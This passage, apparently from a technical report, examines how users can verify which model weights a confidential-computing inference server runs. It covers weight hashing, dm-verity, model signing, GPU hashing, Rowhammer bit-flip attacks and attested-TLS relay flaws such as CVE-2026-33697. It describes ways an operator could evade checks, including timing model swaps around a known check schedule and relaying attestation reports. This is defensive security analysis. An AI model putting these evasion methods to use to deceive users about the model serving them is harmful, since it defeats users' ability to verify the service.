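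The program has to hash the same copy of the weights that it uses. If it reads the files once to hash them and again to load them, the operator's storage system could deliver the advertised weights, 7c41, the first time and the quantized copy, 21fa, the second time, and the report would still show 7c41. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem for training data, and the same reasoning applies to weights. If a dataset fits into the VM's protected memory, the software loads it there and measures it once. If the dataset has to stay on disk, the software measures each record every time it reads it, because the host could have changed the record since the last read.

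The program then needs a place for the result, and the CPU report offers two:

- **Report data.** *PAL\*M* puts its measurements here, together with the result of the GPU's attestation. The field has only 64 bytes, so a program that wants to include a weights hash, a nonce and a public key has to hash them together and send the individual values separately. Each report contains only what the program submits when requesting it.
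- **A runtime measurement register.** The program adds the weights hash to the register and to the log that goes with it. If it later loads 21fa and adds that as well, the entry for 7c41 remains. Phala, which offers confidential computing as a cloud service, records the hash of an application's configuration in RTMR3 this way.

As in the earlier example, the weights hash is only as reliable as the measured software that submits it and any other program in the VM that can write to the field or the register.

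The kernel can do the hashing instead of the server program. Linux's IMA subsystem hashes files when programs access them and logs each file's path and hash. Imamura explains that IMA can secure this log with a TDX runtime register or, on AMD processors, with a virtual TPM. The verifier then has to judge a list of files instead of one number. A hash taken when a program opens a file also doesn't protect later reads from an untrusted disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a feature that protects those reads by building a Merkle tree for a single file and checking every later read against it. Programs can ask the kernel for the file's root hash, so a server could record that hash and then load the file safely.

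The methods differ mainly in which software has to work correctly:

| Method | Where the report covers the weights | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the system image | hash of the system disk | kernel and startup code | a new image for every model |
| Separate disk with dm-verity | root hash in measured settings | kernel and startup code, and that the server uses this disk | slower loading |
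| Server hashes the weights | report data | the server program | a full hash at startup |
| Server hashes the weights | runtime register and log | the server program and any other software that can write to the register | a full hash and a log to check |

With dm-verity, the verifier knows which weights are permitted before the server loads them, and substituted weights fail to load. If the server hashes its own weights instead, substituted weights run normally, and only users who check the report find out. Having the server hash its own weights suits operators who change models often, because they don't need to restart the VM with new settings.

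### Why a signature on the model isn't enough

People who download weights from a public site usually have little evidence of where they came from. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that users have to trust a publisher's description of a model. The industry has begun to address this with model signing, in which a developer signs the weight files before distributing them.

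The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format. The developer hashes each file of the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into the units the model processes), and signs the complete list of hashes. For very large files, the developer can hash portions separately. A recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog in this format since March 2025.

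The signature's guarantee covers the time between signing and verification, so the coalition advises recipients to verify a model again immediately before loading it. In inference, the recipient is the operator, and an API user doesn't see whether the operator ran the check or what the server loaded afterward. Tinfoil adds that a malicious host could alter the disk after the VM had verified the signature. With dm-verity, the check happens during loading, and attestation shows the user that dm-verity is active.

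A signature connects a hash with a developer, which attestation does not do. An attestation report can show that a machine enforces a certain root hash, but the chip maker doesn't know whose model that is. The two hashes can't be compared directly, because a signed list covers individual files, while a dm-verity root hash covers a disk image that contains them. Someone has to build the image from the signed files and confirm that it produces the root hash in the report.

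### Hashing on the GPU

All of these methods hash the weights on the CPU. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara argue that this is slow and that an attacker might change the weights between the CPU's check and the GPU's use of them. They write that hashing 100 GB on a CPU can take several minutes, but they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is only about a minute per 100 GB. They propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead, and they include code for Intel GPUs but few measurements. Their design also depends on TDX Connect, Intel's technology for admitting a GPU to a confidential VM's protected area, and they list hardware attestation as a future feature.

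Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built and tested a system for NVIDIA GPUs. It hashes a model after the weights have arrived in GPU memory, which also works when a server copies them there directly from storage, bypassing the CPU. Each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the results in pairs until one hash remains. As an alternative, Sentry can add the block hashes together:

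model hash = h(1 ‖ block 1) + h(2 ‖ block 2) + … (mod q)

Here h is a hash function, q is a fixed number, and ‖ joins two strings, as before. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can add each hash as soon as it is ready. Each hash must include the block's number, because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum.

Sentry computed a SHA-3 hash tree for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, up to 269 times as fast as the usual CPU software. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across models and methods, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested and occupied 8.6 GB, a small fraction of the size of current large models. The most efficient version needed 54 MB of additional GPU memory for GPT2-XL.

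Sentry alone doesn't solve the remote user's problem, because Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is honest, and on an inference server that would be the operator. They mention confidential GPUs as a way to relax this assumption. Measured software in a confidential VM would have to start the hash on an attested GPU and include the result in the CPU report. On an H100 in confidential mode, authenticated encryption already protects the weights between the VM and the GPU. Hashing them on the GPU would therefore mainly save time, though it could also reveal faults in the parts of the transfer software that NVIDIA hasn't published.

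### Where the reference values come from

A user who receives a root hash or a launch measurement needs a reference value to compare it with. If the operator supplies that value, the user must trust the operator. If the software and weights are open, anyone can calculate the value, as long as the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce exactly the same bytes.

Builds often aren't reproducible, because a different tool version or file order changes the output and therefore the hash. Modelwrap runs in a container with fixed versions of its tools. Tinfoil also gives each combination of file layout and filesystem tools a number, which it calls a pack schema, and never changes a schema after defining it. The root hash then depends only on the Hugging Face commit and the schema. Anyone can run Modelwrap with both and compare the result with the configuration file. For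 a large model, this requires downloading hundreds of gigabytes, so most users will probably rely on someone else to do it.

Checking the VM also requires reference values. CENSUS could reproduce Google's firmware measurement but couldn't inspect the firmware's source code. Tinfoil publishes the source of its firmware and VM image, and says the image is reproducible byte for byte. The expected values also depend on how the system starts. For example, the kernel command line goes into RTMR2 on Cocoon's machines, but Phala's documentation for Google Cloud lists it under RTMR1.

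Users don't each have to rebuild everything, because Tinfoil publishes the measurements that a correct machine should show. When Tinfoil releases a new configuration, an automated process on GitHub calculates these measurements, signs them with a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing service, and enters them in Sigstore's transparency log. Anyone can compare a release with this public record, and nobody should be able to delete an entry from it. Tinfoil's client software downloads the signed measurements and compares them with the CPU's report. It checks one launch measurement on AMD processors, and MRTD and the runtime registers on Intel processors.

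If Tinfoil releases a configuration with a weaker model, the log makes the release public, so an outsider can notice it, rebuild the weight image and object. The log doesn't prevent the release, and it helps only if someone looks. Users who don't rebuild the software also have to trust GitHub, which runs the automated process, and Sigstore, which certifies it.

If a user specifies only the name of a repository, Tinfoil's client accepts any release from it that has a recent confirmation, by default no more than seven days old, so a new release with different weights would pass. The user can instead specify the hash of one release, which fixes its entire contents, including the root hash of the weights. The client then rejects every other release, even one that only repairs a security flaw in the VM image, until the user checks the new version and changes the hash.

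## Can the model change after it has been measured?

An attestation report records measurements from one moment, and the server computes its answers later. Security engineers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A fresh nonce doesn't close this gap. If a server hashes its weights on Monday and signs a report with that nonce on Thursday, the hash still describes Monday's weights.

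The gap also remains with dm-verity, which checks the weights only during loading. A server normally loads them once and then answers from the copy in GPU memory, perhaps for weeks.

### From disk to GPU memory

The weights have separate protections against the host at each stage between disk and GPU. In the confidential VM, AMD processors encrypt memory and also keep a table of which physical memory belongs to which address, so the hypervisor can't substitute another page. On the GPU, according to Gu and colleagues, a compute engine can't access ordinary memory once it has used the protected region. A host therefore shouldn't be able to make a running model fetch its weights from somewhere else.

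*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected the entire time they are on the CPU, on the connection to the GPU, and in GPU memory. This protects them from the host, but protection from software inside the VM is weaker.

| Where the weights are | What stops the host | What stops other software in the VM |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | dm-verity | dm-verity, while the kernel is intact |
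| VM memory | CPU encryption and access control | the kernel's usual separation of programs |
| Staging buffer | authentication tags and message counters | nothing, if the software controls the driver and its keys |
| GPU memory | the GPU's firewall | page tables that separate programs on the GPU |

### Changes that the measured server allows

Inference servers have ordinary features that change the model. For example, vLLM can round weights to 8-bit numbers as it loads them. The operator can also let it attach adapters while it runs.

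An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing the original file. The most common type, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, narrow matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B and A with a width of 16 contain 131,072 in total, or 0.8 percent as many. The original file on disk still hashes to 7c41 when an adapter is in use. Spoczynski and Melara write that a verifier would have to measure both the base model and the adapter, and confirm that they belong together. They say current attestation systems can't cover a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while also letting a verifier check each part efficiently.

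Rounding the weights as they load has much the same effect as serving the quantized copy, 21fa, but the bytes dm-verity checks are still the original ones. Tinfoil also mentions that some providers shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account) when traffic is heavy, which changes the service but not the weights.

A draft model is a less obvious case. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, and the large model checks them together, which saves time. The standard rule accepts a proposed token x with probability

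min(1, p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the large model gives the token and q(x) is the draft model's. After a rejection, the server draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated. The output then has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so the choice of draft model affects only speed. But if an operator loosens the rule until the server accepts nearly every proposal, the small model in effect writes the answers while 7c41 sits in GPU memory.

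The simplest remedy is to forbid these changes in the measured code and settings. With Tinfoil's measured configuration file, for example, adding an 8-bit rounding option to the start command would change the attestation report but not the root hash of the weights, so a verifier who compares only the root hash would miss the change. Someone also has to know what each option does, including defaults that aren't in the command, and check whether any network request can load a model. Forbidding changes also means that every legitimate update requires a new configuration and a restart.

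Operators who often switch models can instead log each load. Measured code adds the hash of every model, adapter and draft model to a runtime measurement register before using it. If a server loads model 7c41 on Monday, 21fa on Tuesday and 7c41 again on Wednesday, a user who connects on Thursday sees all three loads and can reject the server. A user who connected on Monday has to request another report to learn about Tuesday's load. If two models are in memory together, the log doesn't show which of them answered a particular request.

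Linux's IMA can produce such a log for files. Imamura describes policies that allow or deny particular combinations of file path and hash, so a verifier could accept several versions of a system library but only one hash for the weights. IMA wouldn't record an adapter loaded from the network straight into memory, because the adapter is not a file.

### Software compromised after startup

Both remedies assume that the measured software keeps running as written. A public inference server accepts input from anyone, including the operator. If a malformed request triggers a memory error, the sender may be able to run code inside the confidential VM. That code could overwrite the weights in GPU memory or pass prompts to another model. It couldn't erase entries from a runtime measurement register, but it could leave the swap out of the log, so new reports would still show software e09b and weights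 7c41.

Researchers have tried to detect such attacks with control-flow attestation, which records the path a running program takes through its code so that a verifier can look for jumps that shouldn't occur. Huang, Kao and colleagues point out in *EXIA* (2026) that an attacker can evade this by changing only data. Weights are data, so replacing them need not alter the program's path.

EXIA instead records what enters the protected program. A component with higher privileges hashes every input in order, and the program can't tamper with the result. The user calculates the expected hash from the inputs they sent and compares it with the recorded one. If the host has added any other input, the hashes differ. In the team's tests, this slowed inference by 0.5 to 2.6 percent for AlexNet and by 1.2 to 18.3 percent for LeNet-5, depending on batch size. Both are image-recognition networks, tiny by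 current standards. For a language model, the team reports only the slowdown in training, which was 0.47 percent for a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

The current version of EXIA requires the verifier to know every input. A public server runs many users' prompts through the same program, so no user could calculate the expected hash without seeing everyone else's prompts. EXIA would suit a server that works for one customer. EXIA also doesn't rule out bugs triggered by expected inputs, which Huang and colleagues treat as a question of reliability.

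Restarting the VM from its measured image is a cruder defense. It removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the same malformed request will work again until someone fixes the bug.

### Flipped bits in memory

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges. Activating one row of memory cells many thousands of times in quick succession can drain charge from neighboring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

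*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped a total of eight bits in the four memory banks it targeted. A single flip can do a lot of damage if it changes the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight from 0 to 1, because this multiplies the weight by 2^16, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In five image-recognition models, one flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percent.

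A few bit flips can ruin a model but can't turn it into a cheaper one, so they don't help an operator who wants to save money. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more useful attack, which flips bits in the GPU's page tables. These tables determine what memory each program may use, so changing them gives the attacker read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker could then replace the weights.

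Both attacks assume that error-correcting memory (ECC) is off, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on. ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different bit, which the GPU then wrongly repairs. Until 2026, attacks produced too few flips for two or three to land close together.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated this protection on workstation cards. The memory refreshes rows next to those it detects being hammered, so attackers also activate decoy rows to draw the refreshes away from their real targets. Earlier attacks activated the decoys as often as the targets. GPUThor activates the targets much more often and produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an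 hour. The attack could still take control of the host computer from an ordinary GPU program. Even a detected double flip was enough on some systems, because the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program.

Nobody has yet reported the same on the data-center GPUs that run large models. These use HBM, memory stacked inside the GPU package. The GPUHammer website reports no flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30. Neither is a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, and two negative results don't show that HBM is immune. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 row activations. Lin and colleagues also warn that the additional error correction in newer HBM remains vulnerable to multiple flips.

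The attacker also has to run code on the GPU. A confidential VM normally has its GPU to itself, so the host can't run its own program there to hammer the memory. Someone who has already broken into the VM can probably overwrite the weights directly. Rowhammer therefore adds little risk for a confidential H100 that serves one model, but it would matter more if several customers ran their own programs on the same GPU.

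Administrators can watch the GPU's error counters for signs of an attack. But according to Lin and colleagues, the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent triple flips don't trigger the mechanism that retires faulty rows. Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would reveal any flipped bits in them, including those ECC missed.

### A GPU that resets or changes hands

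A GPU can reset after a memory error or when the operator triggers it. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes a host that detaches a GPU and reattaches it, moves it to another VM, or replaces its firmware. After a reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the memory becomes visible again, so a new tenant can't read the old weights.

The confidential VM may keep running when a GPU is disconnected, and the VM's CPU report doesn't change. A signed token from the GPU's earlier attestation also stays valid until it expires. The GPU connected afterward could have older firmware or be a different GPU.

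Measured software should therefore attest the GPU again after every reset, before loading any weights onto it. A script that runs only when the VM boots wouldn't cover a later reset. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds, which would enforce the check. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100, however, the driver and GPU agree on keys first and only the ready flag prevents work from starting, so enforcement depends on the software that sets the flag. A user can request a new GPU report and compare the GPU's identifier with the earlier one, but this detects a replacement only after it has happened.

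### Measuring again

Requesting a fresh report for every session, or even every request, reveals if a VM has restarted with other settings or a runtime measurement register has a new entry. But a fresh report can still contain an old hash of the weights. Duddu and He's server, for example, reuses its startup hash in every later report. The user learns something new about the copy in memory only if the weights are hashed again.

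Hashing time depends on whether a CPU or a GPU does it. Spoczynski and Melara give typical memory speeds of 100 GB per second for CPUs and at least 1 TB per second for GPUs. At those speeds, just reading 140 GB would take 1.4 seconds on a CPU and at most 0.14 seconds on a GPU, and hashing takes longer. They also state that their GPU method needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be about as fast as the GPU can read, but they publish few measurements to support this.

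Suppose measured code hashes the weights in GPU memory every 60 minutes and always detects a wrong model, and swapping models takes two minutes in each direction. An operator who swaps in a cheaper model at a random time and leaves it there is caught after 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. An operator who knows the schedule can load the cheaper model right after each check and restore the advertised one just before the next, so the cheaper model serves undetected for 56 minutes of every hour. In general, with T minutes between checks and s minutes per swap, the cheaper model can serve for T − 2s minutes between checks. With two-minute swaps, that is 6 minutes if checks are 10 minutes apart and zero if they are 4 minutes apart.

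A random schedule removes the safe periods. If a check is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one took place, the probability that the cheap model serves for a total of U minutes unseen is

P(unseen) = e^(−U/T)

where T is now the average time between checks. For one check an hour on average:

| Total time the cheap model serves | Unseen with a known hourly schedule | Unseen with a random schedule |
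|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% | 92% |
| 56 minutes | 100% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 100% | 0.03% |

The random schedule needs no more checks on average, but it takes longer to catch an operator who carelessly leaves a cheap model in place. Detection takes 60 minutes on average instead of 30, because some of the random intervals are long. Making one check at a random moment in each clock hour is a poor compromise, since an operator who sees a check at ten past the hour knows there won't be another for at least 50 minutes.

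These figures assume that the operator can't restore the advertised model after a check has begun. If the server has five minutes to respond and a swap takes two, checking at random times doesn't help. An operator with enough GPU memory could also keep both models loaded, let the checks hash 7c41, and answer users from 21fa. The checking code therefore has to identify which copy the server uses, and an intruder must not be able to alter that code. Even then, users may receive answers from the wrong model before a check fails.

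### Sampling layers on a device

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach to repeated checks, designed for phones and similar devices. It is meant to let a device maker block unauthorized models, for example after a reseller has replaced the one the maker installed. The model runs outside the TEE because these devices often have only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory.

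Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer of the model outputs a hidden signature, or watermark, when given certain secret inputs. During use, a timer in the TEE triggers a check after every f tokens. The TEE picks k layers at random, copies them into an enlarged protected area, runs the secret inputs through them and checks their outputs for the signatures. If any bit of a signature is wrong, the device resets.

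If the model has M layers and an attacker has altered t of them, the probability of escaping r rounds of checks is

P(evasion) = [ C(M − t, k) / C(M, k) ]^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that one random sample contains only unaltered layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. With 4 of them altered and 4 sampled per round, the fraction is 35,960 / 58,905, or 0.61. A conversation of 1,000 tokens with a check every 100 has 10 rounds, which reduces the attacker's chance to about 0.7 percent. An attacker who alters only one layer escapes each round with probability 32/36, and all 10 with probability 31 percent. It would take 40 rounds, or 4,000 tokens, to bring that below 1 percent. Replacing every layer fails in the first round.

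The checks made generating a token 8 to 9 percent slower on average, whereas running the whole model inside the TEE took several times as long. But AttestLLM assumes that the operating system is trustworthy. A hypervisor relies on it to track the memory pages that hold the model. This tracking is meant to stop anyone from presenting the watermarked model for checking while running another, or from attaching an adapter. On a rented server, the host's operating system belongs to the party that the user distrusts. A measured kernel in a confidential VM might do the tracking instead. The watermark also changes the weights, so they no longer match a published hash, and checking it requires secrets that an outside user doesn't have.

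A server could use the same sampling with ordinary hashes. Measured code could pick 1,000 random blocks of the 140 GB model in GPU memory and compare them with the hash tree. This requires the server to keep the weights there in their original form, because a quantized copy would differ in practically every block and fail immediately. If an attacker had altered 1 percent of the roughly 34 million blocks, the chance that the check would miss it is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 percent, but the check would almost always miss a change to a single block.

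## How does a user know the measured machine is the one answering?

An operator could own one attested server and twenty cheaper ones. When a user's program sends nonce 58d2, the operator forwards it to the attested server and passes back the genuine report, which lists software e09b and weights 7c41. Every check in the earlier four-step exchange succeeds. The operator then runs the user's prompt on one of the cheaper servers, which holds the quantized copy, 21fa.

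Channel binding ties the attestation report to the encrypted connection that carries the prompt. This is meant to ensure that only the measured machine can read the prompt and answer it.

### A key that stays inside the confidential VM

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. A TLS 1.3 connection begins with a handshake in which the client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and the server picks a secret number y and sends g^y. Both sides can now calculate g^xy, which an eavesdropper can't, and they derive their encryption keys from it. The client doesn't yet know who is at the other end, so the server also sends a certificate containing a public key and signs the handshake messages with the matching private key.

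For an ordinary website, a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to the site's name. In attested TLS, an attestation report vouches for the key, as in CENSUS's test on Google Cloud. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) placed the report inside the certificate, so that existing TLS software needed few changes. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, describes a system of this kind that runs AI features on users' messages:

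1. The client starts a TLS connection. Its first message contains a fresh nonce.
2. Measured software in the confidential VM generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the VM.
3. The software puts the nonce and other evidence into a bundle. It then requests an AMD report with two hashes in the report data, one of the public key and one of the bundle.
4. It puts the report and the bundle into a certificate for the public key, signs the certificate with the private key and sends it to the client.
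5. The client checks the report and the nonce. It also hashes the public key from the certificate and refuses the connection if the result differs from the hash in the report data.

Suppose the attestation report contains c3f8, the hash of the attested server's public key. An operator who wants to answer from a cheap server can present that server's own key, but that key's hash isn't in the report. The operator can also present the attested server's public key, but can't sign the handshake without the matching private key. The operator can pass the encrypted traffic through unchanged, but then the attested server gives the answer.

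The protection lasts only as long as the private key stays secret. Because the hardware doesn't check the report data, the user has to know that software e09b generates the key in the VM and never exports it. A bug could still leak the key, and poor random numbers could make it predictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signaling success.

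### Diversion and relay

Two kinds of attack on attested TLS are easy to confuse. In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends at a different machine running the same measured software. In a relay attack, the client accepts a report from one machine for a connection that ends at another, which can run any software.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes diversion. According to slides from the FOSDEM conference (2026), diversion is possible because nothing authenticates the server's identity without a certificate from a recognized authority, and the measurements don't include its host name. An identical instance in another data center therefore passes every check.

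Diversion alone does little harm to a user who only wants to know which model is answering, because the identical instance should enforce the same weights, 7c41. It becomes dangerous when the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine. Requiring an ordinary certificate as well would stop outsiders but not the operator, which already holds the certificate for its own service. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organization sign the identifiers of the chips it manages. This form of custody endorsement could limit both attacks.

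Relay is the attack that the operator with twenty cheap servers needs.

### Seven ways to bind, and why they fail

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested systems that attest the server during the TLS handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tried seven options for what the server puts in its report data, and none prevented relay.

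| Content of the report data | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | no product listed |
| Early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | no product listed |
| The server's public key | no product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | no product listed |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
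| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | an IETF draft that its authors later withdrew |

The test was whether a report belongs to exactly one connection:

client accepts report R with secret a, and server issued R with secret b ⇒ a = b

The team applied this to three secrets: the shared value g^xy, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts application data, such as prompts. The application data key matters most to a user, but it depends on all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, and the server has to produce its report before then. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can at best bind a report to the handshake key.

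Some of the seven methods are harder to attack than others. If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and return its report, as in the example with the cheap servers. An early exporter doesn't help much, because the attacker can forward the client's first message too. If the report data contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key. With that key, the attacker can choose their own y, sign the handshake as if they were the measured machine, and read everything the client sends. If the software generates a new key for each connection, as Meta's does, the attacker has to obtain it before the handshake ends.

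An operator who can't get into the confidential VM could therefore exploit the nonce-only design but not the designs that include the key. Those designs fail only after something else goes wrong, such as a software bug or a physical attack. This is still a serious weakness, because a single stolen key lets an unprotected machine pass as an attested one.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' replies

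The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed on March 26. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697* names one product, Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on confidential data. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. An attacker who extracts the TLS private key can relay or divert a session, and the record lists no complete workaround. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and the attack complexity high.

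SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* connects the CVE to Meta's Private Processing and to Contrast, Edgeless Systems' product for running software containers in confidential VMs. The researchers found both designs vulnerable to relay attacks, but the CVE doesn't list them.

The vendors responded differently:

- **Cocos AI** accepted the finding in *TLS and TEEs* and set out a plan to fix its design. In August it published two more advisories. One concerned a verifier that could accept an AMD report whose report data was empty, in which case the report wasn't tied to any key.
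- **Edgeless Systems** published an advisory in July acknowledging that its attestation was susceptible to relay, according to Sardar and colleagues.
- **Privasys**, another vendor of confidential computing software, moved two of its projects to attestation after the handshake in September.
- **Meta** doesn't appear to have answered the relay finding publicly, though its design has changed. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in an August version of the same draft, listed it as using only the client's nonce. The September version lists an updated specification that adds the server's public key, and still calls it vulnerable.

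Meta had already paid Trail of Bits for an outside audit. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) includes the lesson that attestations need freshness guarantees. Sardar (2026) points out that this extensive review didn't use formal methods and that the relay weakness remained afterward.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research broke one way of tying attestation to a connection but left the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the description fits the evidence because none of the relay attacks forges a report. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw's score of 7.5 is higher than those of several hardware attacks. That comparison is weak because physical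 attacks such as TEE.fail have no score. Sardar and colleagues also list 14 published advisories, but three of the entries are for the original Cocos AI flaw.

### Attesting after the handshake

The researchers prefer to fix the problem by finishing the TLS handshake first. Both ends of the connection can then calculate an exporter, a value derived from the connection's secrets for use by other software. The server puts this value and a nonce in its report data, and the client compares the server's exporter value with its own.

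An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine. The two connections have different secrets and therefore different exporter values, so the machine's report doesn't match the client's connection. Stealing the server's signing key is no longer enough, because the attacker would also have to make the measured software request a report containing the exporter value from the client's connection. The software must therefore never let an outsider choose that value, and the client must hold back its prompt until it has checked the report. The extra exchange takes time, but a client can repeat it on a long-lived connection.

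The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is discussing how to standardize this. *Formal Proof of Insecurity of Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposal for Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) bases its proposal on RFC 9261, an existing standard for authenticating a party after a TLS connection is open. In slides for the IETF's March 2026 meeting, the proposal's supporters asked the group to adopt it while their formal analysis was unfinished. Sardar has worked on both the attacks and the proposal.

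A rival draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps attestation in the handshake and adds a way to attest again later. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding value contains no shared secret and so doesn't stop relay. They also argue that attesting during the handshake only adds complexity if attestation afterward is necessary anyway. *SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that the group's protocols use a separate binding value for each direction of each session.

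### TLSLatch

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, present TLSLatch, which binds a report to the server's half of the key exchange. This half, Y = g^y, is public, but only someone who knows y can use it to decrypt the client's traffic. The report data contains

b = H(server tag, group, Y)

where H is a hash function and "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange.

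A small program in the confidential VM watches for handshake messages that the VM's own TLS software sends, and requests a report for the Y in each one. It never accepts a Y from outside. On the user's computer, another program lets the client's first message through and holds back everything after it. This second program calculates b from the Y that arrived, compares it with the report, and releases the held data only if they match. Neither the application nor the TLS library needs to change.

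A stolen signing key doesn't defeat this. The thief can sign a handshake with their own y, but the confidential VM won't attest the resulting Y. If the thief forwards the VM's Y instead, they can't decrypt what the client sends. The security argument rests on four assumptions:

- Nobody can forge reports or find two inputs with the same hash.
- The approved software uses a new y for each connection and never lets it leave the VM.
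- The client sends no protected data before both the report and the ordinary TLS checks pass.
- TLS 1.3 encryption is sound.

Sardar and colleagues consider a shared secret in the binding value necessary. TLSLatch doesn't have one either, and it wasn't among their seven methods. The two groups disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what an attacker can steal. Gu, Chen and colleagues accept that an attacker who copied y would defeat TLSLatch, but y is used for only one connection, whereas a signing key may authenticate many.

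The team measured TLSLatch's overhead on servers with processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 57 to 66 percent less time than a gateway that wraps the application's TLS connection in a second encrypted tunnel. The team ran the tests in a confidential VM and did not mention a GPU, so the results are weak evidence of the total delay on an inference server. TLSLatch also has a batch mode that confirms many connections together afterward. This mode has less overhead, but a user may learn that a connection went to the wrong machine only after receiving the answers.

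### One address, many servers

A large service puts many servers behind one internet address, and a load balancer chooses one for each new connection. Suppose eight servers share an address, seven with measurement 7c41 and one with 21fa. A client attests a 7c41 server, then sends 20 prompts over new connections without checking again. If the load balancer chooses at random, the chance that at least one prompt reaches the 21fa server is 1 − (7/8)^20, or 93 percent. An operator who controls the load balancer can send every attestation request to a 7c41 server and every prompt to the 21fa server.

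The client therefore has to check a report for each connection. How well this works depends on where the encryption ends. With TLS passthrough, the load balancer forwards traffic without decrypting it and the connection ends in a confidential VM, so the client can check whichever server it reaches. If a gateway decrypts the traffic instead, binding the report to the outer connection identifies only the gateway. Keeping the model server as the endpoint then requires a second layer of encryption that the gateway can't remove, as in Alibaba's confidential inference service.

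TLS session resumption, which lets a client continue an earlier session without a full handshake, can undermine the check. Servers behind one address often share the keys for resumption, so the session may continue on a server that the client never attested. Gu, Chen and colleagues turn resumption off for this reason. Copying one attested private key to every server causes a similar problem, because one leak exposes all of them.

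A router inside a confidential VM can be the genuine endpoint of the user's connection and still send the prompt to any model server. In Meta's system, the client attests a front-end program called the orchestrator, which attests the machines that run the models. The user's assurance about the weights therefore depends on the orchestrator's measured code rejecting any model server that doesn't enforce 7c41. If that code accepts several models, the user can't tell from the connection which one answered.

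### Signing each answer

Signed responses could settle that question. The measured software on the model server would generate a signing key, put the hash of its public half in the report data, and sign every answer:

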